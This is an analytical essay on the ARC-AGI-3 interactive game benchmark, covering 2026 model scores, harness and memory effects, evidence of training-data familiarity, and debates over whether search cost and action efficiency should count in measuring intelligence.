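ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic mechanism, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

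The designers tried to make each game new. They avoided letters, numbers and resemblances to existing video games. They also compared the games with one another, and considered two games too similar if a single program could play both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the hidden tasks resembled the public ones. In ARC-AGI-3, the hidden games are harder and mostly use mechanisms that don't occur in the public ones. There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, and 55 of the hidden games make up the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses for commercial models.

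At first, the leading models scored close to zero on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved 88.1% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks in Imbue's tests without a harness. At least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed all its levels. A model could complete some levels and still score near zero, because ARC-AGI-3 gives very little credit for a level won with many more actions than people need. But if the models' skill at static puzzles had been a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, they would probably have done better on the games.

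ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two slightly newer models failed. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize had coding agents compare 160 of the models' games with a written strategy for each game, and then people checked the findings.

Both models often mistook a new game for an existing one, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions looking for that game's rules. They also identified what a key did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint, but it never planned to turn the container to the right side and then dip it.

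Opus also won a level with a wrong theory, the equivalent of a false positive. It finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions, when its theory was that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them.

These replays are some of the most direct evidence for the training explanation. The models used knowledge of familiar games even where it didn't apply, and it misled them. But they also identified parts of the new rules correctly, so they weren't just reusing old ones.

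### The rise of ARC-AGI-3 scores

Some of the early failure was due to ARC Prize's testing software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part.

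OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with two setups. With ARC Prize's harness, the model scored 13.3%. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and had it summarise old material instead of losing it, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. Losing earlier reasoning and material therefore explains a good part of the model's low score, but not all of it.

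According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended its harness by saying that it treats all companies' models alike. By September, ARC Prize was publishing two scores for some models. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while its "Provider Adapter" harness uses the company's own system for preserving hidden reasoning and shortening long histories. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's results list with the standard-harness scores that Faisal reports for the last three models.

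| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

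Six months after the launch, a model's score had gone from under 1% to nearly 100%. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores with the standard harness and with its reasoning preserved seems to come mostly from memory. ARC Prize reports that with the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the highest setting. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 98.4% at each of those settings, so extra effort made almost no difference. When a model has to reconstruct its understanding after every move, more reasoning can evidently make up for some of what it loses.

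The table also shows that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 is a poor predictor of the score on ARC-AGI-3. The six models are within six points of each other on ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles, but their standard scores on ARC-AGI-3's games range from 8% to 81%. The mismatch is even larger for smaller models. Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the difference may come from memory over hundreds of moves, which static puzzles don't test, rather than from the ability to find rules.

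Entrants to ARC Prize's own competition had to run their systems offline. Tufa Labs, a research company, won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. The team that had won on ARC-AGI-2 came second, 1.40 points behind Tufa and 11.86 ahead of third place, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The entrants had months to build software for this kind of game, so their scores do not reflect first attempts in the way a person's would. But the contest used hidden games with mostly unfamiliar mechanisms, which means the systems had learned something more general than how to play the 25 public games.

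### Trying actions and testing programs

The solver of a static task has all the evidence from the start and can test programs on it freely, but the player of an ARC-AGI-3 game has to gather evidence by acting. Each action beyond what people need lowers the score, and ARC Prize ends a commercial model's run on a level after five times as many actions as the median person needs.

The designers required that a player choosing actions at random win each level, except the introductory ones, at most once in 10,000 tries. Such a player would win five of these levels in a row at most once in 10^20 tries. The introductory levels are easier to win by chance. In the game ls20, a random player wins the first level about once in 355 tries.

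GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, too few for mass trial and error in the game itself. ARC Prize observed that the model turned the games into compact symbolic models, writing their mechanisms as logical rules and inventing a DSL-like shorthand to track the situation and plan moves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections.

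A symbolic model of a game is a kind of candidate program. It predicts what each action will do, and the player can check it against every past move without taking another action, just as a solver filters programs on the demonstration pairs. Several winners of the 2026 competition made use of this. For example, Alexis Fox and her co-authors won first prize for papers with a system that stores all of the language model's observations and actions and lets it search them with code.

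In a game, unlike a static task, a player can gather more evidence. Suppose a key has moved a block one cell to the right, towards a nearby wall. This fits both a rule that the key always moves the block right and a rule that it moves the block towards the nearest wall. In a static task, a solver can only take a vote or use its two attempts to submit both answers. A player can instead move the block to the left side and press the key again to see which way it goes. A well-chosen action can rule out many wrong rules at once, so a player who understands what is uncertain needs far fewer actions than one who tries things blindly.

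This makes it unlikely that large-scale trial and error explains the ARC-AGI-3 scores. A model can rehearse moves in its reasoning without using up actions, but it first has to work out the rules from what would be few observations even for a person.

The result concerns models from late 2026, so it can't show how o3-preview solved static tasks two years earlier. It also doesn't show whether the later models worked out the games from general knowledge or had practised on thousands of similar games.

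### Evidence that models knew the puzzles

In one reasoning chain, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These match the colours in ARC's own display, but ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. Chollet and colleagues cite the colour names as a sign that the model was familiar with ARC, and the paper *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that ARC data is well represented in the model's training.

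That conclusion is sound but limited. The public tasks have been online since 2019, along with many programs that display them in these colours, so a model could learn the colour code from ordinary web pages. The slip doesn't show that Google trained the model on millions of generated puzzles, which is the Foundation's larger suspicion, or how many points the familiarity was worth. Beger and colleagues give a better idea of the size of the effect. When they replaced the digits with symbols, GPT-5.2 scored about 14 points lower on ARC-AGI-1, though some of the drop may have come from the grids being harder to read.

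A second kind of evidence is the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks, since a model that had memorised public tasks should do better on them. With six samples per task, o3-preview scored 82.8% on the public tasks and 75.7% on the semi-private ones. The gap is smaller for Claude Opus 5. At the highest effort, according to ARC Prize's list of results, it passed 114 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks (95%) and scored 90.4% on the semi-private set. With 120 tasks in each set, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. On ARC-AGI-1, it passed 395 of the 400 public tasks (98.75%) and scored 97.5% on the semi-private ones.

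These gaps are so small that memorised answers can account for little of Opus 5's scores. But the gap would also stay small if a company trained a model on a vast number of similar puzzles, because both scores would rise together. Chollet and colleagues are most concerned about this kind of training, and only testing on a different kind of puzzle could reveal it.

Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, is one test of whether the scores carry over to new puzzles. Opus 5 was the first leading model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, as The Decoder points out, so Anthropic could have prepared it for such games. Nobody outside the company knows whether it did. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored well above Anthropic's Fable models, which scored about 20%. On Witness, it scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Moonshot AI's open model Kimi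 K3. Its lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

In one of the Witness games, which had common mechanisms, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data specific to the genre.

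Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a game with familiar mechanisms may not test novelty, and that a poor result in one unusual game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Ning later said that Opus 5 had improved across Witness, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Ning expects interactive puzzles to develop as programming tests did, with companies training for the main benchmark first and models gradually learning to handle a wider range.

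The sizes of the two gains are hard to compare because ARC-AGI-3 squares a model's efficiency. A model that goes from using twice as many actions as people to using the same number raises its score on a level from 25% to 100%. The same improvement could look modest on a benchmark that counts levels won. Still, a model that can name the rules before it moves has recognised the game rather than worked it out. Opus 5's lead on ARC-AGI-3 probably came partly from practice with similar games and partly from a broader improvement.

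OpenAI, however, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, won a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training cutoff. The game is the sequel to a very popular one that people have written a great deal about, so it was only partly new to the model.

### Harnesses on unfamiliar games

People can also bring knowledge of a puzzle into a solver through its harness. The ARC Prize Foundation tested this before the launch of ARC-AGI-3. It hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses for three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tried the harnesses on all the public games, including those the researchers had not seen.

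On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On the game BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The Foundation concludes that gains from a specially built harness don't carry over from games its builders have seen to games they haven't. The TR87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and make moves well enough to win, so something else caused its usual failure.

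The example does not fully support the conclusion drawn from it. The Foundation names three games as the researchers' targets, and neither TR87 nor BP35 is among them. If the researchers had not worked on TR87, the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. Two games are too few to show how far it carries over.

Later results from the competition support the Foundation's point better. The leading entry in June 2026 was an early version of the system that Tufa Labs won with in December. In this system, a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, writes and runs Python as it plays. Tufa found that tools its team had hand-made for the games lowered the score. The third-placed entry included software to propose several actions and choose among them, but its best run had all of this switched off. ARC Prize reports that the entry's author also found results on the public games to be an unreliable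 guide to results on the hidden ones.

Memory helped far more widely than hand-made strategies. Preserving the model's reasoning raised every score in the table for which ARC Prize has figures with and without it, on hidden games that no harness builder had seen. A hand-made strategy helps only if it also works in the next game, whereas a harness that preserves reasoning adds no information about the games, so nothing in it could fail to fit a new one.

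### A test with known training data

Outsiders can only guess what is new to a commercial model. Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, avoided this problem by making his own puzzles and training small systems on them from scratch. His 14 training tasks used a few operations, such as mirroring the grid, shifting its contents by one cell and turning the coloured cells green. Seven test tasks combined these operations in new ways. For example, the training tasks included shifting, recolouring, and mirroring with recolouring, but never shifting with recolouring.

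Ouellette compared two main approaches. His program-synthesis system, GridCoder 2, writes a program in a DSL one instruction at a time. It runs each instruction and feeds the result back to its neural network to get candidates for the next instruction. If a path looks unpromising, the search returns to an earlier one.

The other approach, *test-time fine-tuning*, briefly retrains a model on a task's demonstration pairs before it predicts the output grid. This method was the breakthrough of the 2024 competition. Ouellette used a system that came second that year, but removed its pretrained weights and any changes to the training puzzles that would have given away the test tasks.

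| System | New combinations solved |
|---|---|
| GridCoder 2 | 80% |
| Ouellette's earlier GridCoder, whose network doesn't see the results of each step | 43% |
| GridCoder 2's network without the search | 10% |
| Test-time fine-tuning | 10% |

Each system tried ten examples of every test task, with three minutes for each. Ouellette also ran an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary program search, with the language model GPT-4.1 mini. This version solved all ten examples of the easiest task, which was to shift everything to the left, and no examples of the other tasks.

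The poor result for fine-tuning seems to conflict with its success in the competition, so Ouellette restored the pretrained weights and the full set of altered training puzzles. The method then solved 90% of the examples, compared with 50% without the fine-tuning step. With the altered puzzles but no pretrained weights, fine-tuning solved 36%.

None of the 14 training tasks moves anything left, but one moves everything right. Rotating that puzzle by half a turn to create extra training data makes it a puzzle about moving left. Fine-tuning's score on the shift-left task rose from 0% to 90% once the altered puzzles were back in the training data, because the task was no longer new. Ouellette concludes that fine-tuning mainly brings out what a model already knows. He found no good evidence that the model learns new rules on the spot.

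Ouellette's comparison is uneven, because GridCoder 2 got credit for any program that reproduced the output of the one pair it was shown, while the fine-tuned model had to predict the output for a grid whose answer it had not seen. He praises one of GridCoder 2's programs for leaving out the step that clears the left-hand column, which was unnecessary because that column was already empty. The shortened program would fail on a grid with coloured cells in that column, so it is a false positive, and an unknown share of the 80% may be false positives too.

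Comparing GridCoder 2 with and without its search is more reliable, since both versions had the same advantage. The network had learned the operations, but its single best guess rarely combined them in a new way, while a search through its suggestions did so most of the time. Ouellette considered blind enumeration hopeless within the time limit, so the network must have narrowed the search a great deal. In this small case, the system recombined known operations by trying many candidates, so the compute and adaptation readings describe different aspects of the same process.

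However, the method can solve a task only if its language has the operations the task needs. Ouellette added 11 operations and six training tasks, then tested GridCoder 2 on the 1,000 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-2. It solved 15 of the 18 tasks that its domain-specific language could express. Most of the other 982 could not be expressed because the language had no way to pick out an object in a grid.

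## Whether the cost of the search counts against it

GridCoder 2 solved most of its new combinations of operations, but only by searching through many candidate programs. Some researchers would rate a solver higher if it found the same rules in two or three tries. They treat efficiency as part of intelligence, so their judgment depends on which resources they count.

### The argument from efficiency

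In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) accept that a large enough data centre could test the 100 million programs per task that GPT-4o would need for ARC-AGI-1, but they deny that this would be general intelligence. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, calls efficiency a hallmark of intelligence and suggests that evolution may have favoured it because early organisms had to find food and avoid predators.

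The idea that intelligence should reduce search is much older than ARC. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, argued in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, that solving a problem always involves search. The number of possibilities usually grows exponentially with the length of the solution, and they thought the task of intelligence was to avoid exploring most of them. They therefore didn't see a long search as a sign of intelligence, and they expected a solver with enough knowledge to go almost straight to the answer.

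Chollet's 2019 definition also treats intelligence as efficiency, but only in the use of prior knowledge and experience. He left out computing effort, time, energy and risk because he thought the efficient use of information was the most useful thing to measure at the time, and often a fair proxy for energy and risk.

In Chollet's formula, experience means new information, which a solver gets from an ARC task's demonstration pairs. Running another candidate program on the same pairs adds no outside information, so a solver that tests 100 million programs has no more experience than one that tests two. The formula therefore doesn't penalise a large search. Even in the 2024 talk, Chollet measures efficiency by how little data a solver needs, while Knoop objects to the number of programs it tests.

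Newell and Simon also disagree with Chollet about knowledge. They credit a solver for knowledge that shortens its search, whereas Chollet's formula divides by that knowledge. If a company trained a model on millions of similar puzzles and the model then wrote the right program on its first try, Newell and Simon's standard would rate it highly, but Chollet's would not. A short search therefore doesn't rebut the view that the score reflects training.

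### The price of a correct answer

When ARC Prize tested o3-preview, it put the cost of hiring a person at about $5 a task. By its latest estimate, the larger o3-preview run cost $4,560 a task, about 900 times as much.

A similar score soon became very cheap. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in July 2026 scored 89.0% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 at two cents a task.

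Better harnesses also lowered the cost. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) used an older DeepSeek model with its reasoning mode off. In its harness, several copies of the model look for patterns in the demonstrations, and another copy turns their findings into a program. If the program fails on the demonstrations, that copy can have other copies search again. The harness raised the model's score on the public tasks from 15.5% to 67.25%.

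| Solver | Year | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berman's evolved Python functions | 2024 | 53.6% | about $29 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Berman's English instructions | 2025 | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| Moghe and Chin's harness | 2026 | 67.25% (public tasks) | $0.62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

The price fell by a factor of 228,000 in the 19 months between o3-preview and DeepSeek's model. Cheaper hardware explains very little of this. Knoop says that the cost of computing has fallen about a hundredfold per decade since 1940, which would roughly halve it over 19 months. Part of the drop may reflect OpenAI's profit margin, since ARC Prize used a retail price for a model that OpenAI never sold. But DeepSeek's model must also have used far fewer tokens. Even at only ten cents per million tokens, its two-cent price would cover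 200,000 tokens, compared with o3-preview's 57 million.

An objection based only on price therefore no longer holds, at least for ARC-AGI-1. But price was always a poor measure of how well a solver thinks. If computing had been 1,000 times cheaper, o3-preview's 1,024 samples would have cost $4.56, slightly less than hiring a person, but the search would have been the same. The arrival of a cheaper model also doesn't change how o3-preview found its answers.

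A low price can also mean that the developers did much of the work earlier, in training. Cognizant trained and tested its small ARC-only model in about four hours on one graphics processor. If the processor rents for $3 an hour, that comes to about three cents per task. By Chollet's definition, all of that training counts against the model, even if it cost little.

DeepSeek's cheap models may have had similar practice. ARC Prize reports that the newer V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 5.81% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, though the games also test memory over many moves, which may explain part of the gap.

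People are still much cheaper than the best models at those games. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 per 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or at most about $18 a game. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the 55-game semi-private set cost $18,817, or about $342 a game.

ARC Prize suggests that the energy a person's brain uses is a closer match for an AI's costs than the person's pay. At electricity prices, that energy costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. But the model's price also has to cover hardware, staff and profit, so a fair comparison would use electricity for both.

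### How many ideas people try

Knoop says that people doing an ARC task "see" a couple of possible solutions and check them in their heads, and that they certainly don't test millions of programs. The main studies of people solving these tasks record what they did rather than the ideas they considered, so the evidence on how many solutions people consider is indirect.

The number of answers people submit fits his claim. In the H-ARC study, LeGris and colleagues found that people who solved an evaluation task needed 1.4 attempts on average, and most often just one. In an earlier study, *Fast and flexible* (2021), Johnson, Vong and colleagues tested 95 people on 40 easier tasks and found an average of 1.59 attempts. But both studies allowed only three attempts, and the H-ARC average leaves out people who never found the answer. People can also reject any number of ideas before they submit one.

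The H-ARC records contain 344,569 actions on the evaluation tasks, or about 44 for each submitted answer. This count doesn't show how many ideas people tried because, as *ARCTraj* (2025) explains, H-ARC mainly logs edits to individual cells. Someone who knows the rule from the start may still need dozens of actions to draw the answer.

The time people spend thinking is more useful because it limits how many ideas they can have. Johnson and colleagues found that people waited an average of 36 seconds before their first action. Most then set the output grid to the size they intended or copied the test input, which suggests that many already had at least part of a rule in mind.

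LeGris and colleagues estimated thinking time by adding up pauses of five seconds or more, excluding time spent writing descriptions. On evaluation tasks that people solved, this came to 97 seconds per attempt. If thinking of a rule and checking it against the demonstrations takes five seconds, that is enough time for about 20 rules. People can also think while they click, but an average attempt lasted only 6 minutes and 39 seconds, enough for about 400 rules even at the implausible rate of one per second.

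Knoop is therefore right that people don't generate and test thousands of programs, let alone millions. Nobody knows whether they consider two ideas or 20. These estimates also cover only conscious ideas. Noticing at once that two shapes are mirror images may take a great deal of unconscious visual processing, and nobody knows how to express that processing as a number of candidate programs.

People also seem to make good use of a failed attempt. In H-ARC, a second attempt raised people's success rate on evaluation tasks by about 26% in relative terms, compared with 9% for Greenblatt's GPT-4o system. LeGris and colleagues take this as a sign that people are better at correcting themselves. But the comparison favors people, because they learned that their first answer was wrong before they tried again, while Greenblatt's system submitted the answers with the most votes.

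Together, the H-ARC participants solved 99% of the evaluation tasks, but they submitted about 20 answers per task (7,820 in all) to do so, far more than the three attempts each person had.

The objection about the number of tries was strongest against Greenblatt's system, which used 2,048 programs per task. It is weaker against later solvers that did better with a few dozen candidates or fewer. A model can still discard many ideas within one long chain of thought, but a person can also do this while thinking for 97 seconds.

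### Paying for each action

Unlike a bad candidate program, a bad move in a game can do harm, and ARC-AGI-3 is the only version of the benchmark that charges for such trials. A completed level earns

(actions people needed ÷ actions the solver took)².

The human count is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions and an AI system 100. The ratio is 0.1, which is squared, so the system gets 1% of the credit. A commercial model would get no credit in this example, because ARC Prize stops a commercial model's run on a level after five times the human count, which here is 50 actions. A level completed right at that limit earns 4%.

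Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes even moderate waste, since a solver that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25% instead of 50%. The ratio is capped at 1.15, so finding a two-move trick on one level can't make up for failures on others.

Later levels also carry more weight. In a five-level game, the first level counts for one fifteenth of the score and the last for five fifteenths. A solver that finishes only the first two levels, as efficiently as people do, gets 20% for the game. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as people do gets only 25%.

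Counting actions against the score comes close to counting experience in Chollet's sense, since a player gets new information by acting, but a repeated move that reveals nothing new also counts. The Foundation also treats the number of actions as a measure of risk, since a player who takes fewer is less exposed to the game's hazards.

The rule does not count reasoning, tool use or retries inside the model, so a model can write a million words before it presses a key without penalty. In one test, ARC Prize watched GPT-6 Astra play a maze game with guards and moving patrols, using an outside harness that let the model run its own code. The model wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols. A route-finding program can try thousands of routes without using any actions.

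The Foundation says that counting actions penalises brute force, but the count includes only actions in the game itself, not those a model tries in a simulation. This is reasonable, because a model has to learn how a game works before it can simulate it.

More reasoning can reduce the cost of a run. With ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning switched off, and 62.7% for $26,098 at the highest reasoning setting. The second run presumably cost less because the model needed fewer moves.

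A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't use actions efficiently. ARC Prize's instructions tell the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, the instructions don't mention how the scoring works, so the model has no particular reason to save actions.

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that the number of actions would still distinguish people from AI, even on games both could win. GPT-6 Astra then needed fewer actions than the median person on nearly every level. ARC Prize now says that brute-force systems still waste actions, but the leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

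### Whether the method matters if the answers are right

One can also reject the efficiency argument altogether, because how a solver finds its answers may not matter if it reliably handles tasks it has never seen. A drug found by screening 10,000 compounds works as well as one designed from theory. In its report on o3, ARC Prize similarly treated the high cost mainly as an economic problem that would shrink. Knoop and Chollet themselves describe intelligence as the ability to deal with new situations, and a slow, wasteful solver could have that ability.

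This view depends on the word "reliably". Nobody can test a solver on every future task, so people have to predict how it will do, partly from its method. Beger and colleagues found that o3's unintended rules led to a wrong grid almost half the time, while its intended rules almost always led to a correct one. Someone who looked only at the correct grids would have missed this difference.

A more serious problem is that a solver benefits from many tries only if it has a way to identify the right one. In ARC, the demonstration pairs provide a very good way to do this. The simpler version of Moghe and Chin's harness wrote five candidates per task and chose among them by how well they fit the demonstrations. This achieved about 95% of what a perfect choice among the same candidates would have. When the harness failed, it was usually because none of the candidates was correct, so writing a wider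 range of them helped more than choosing better would have.

Suppose one solver is right once in 1,000 tries and another is right nine times in ten. With a good filter and enough tries, both can do well on ARC. On a question with no filter, the first solver produces 999 wrong answers for every right one and can't tell them apart. Voting won't help if a wrong answer is more common than the right one. The number of tries a solver needs helps to predict where else it will work, so it matters even to someone who cares only about results.

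The ARC Prize Foundation notes that exact checks on a model's answers are expensive to build. Mathematics already has proof checkers and programming has software tests, so a solver whose guesses are mostly wrong can still do valuable work in those fields if it makes enough of them. It would be little help in deciding where a city should build a hospital, because no quick test can pick the best of 1,000 proposals.
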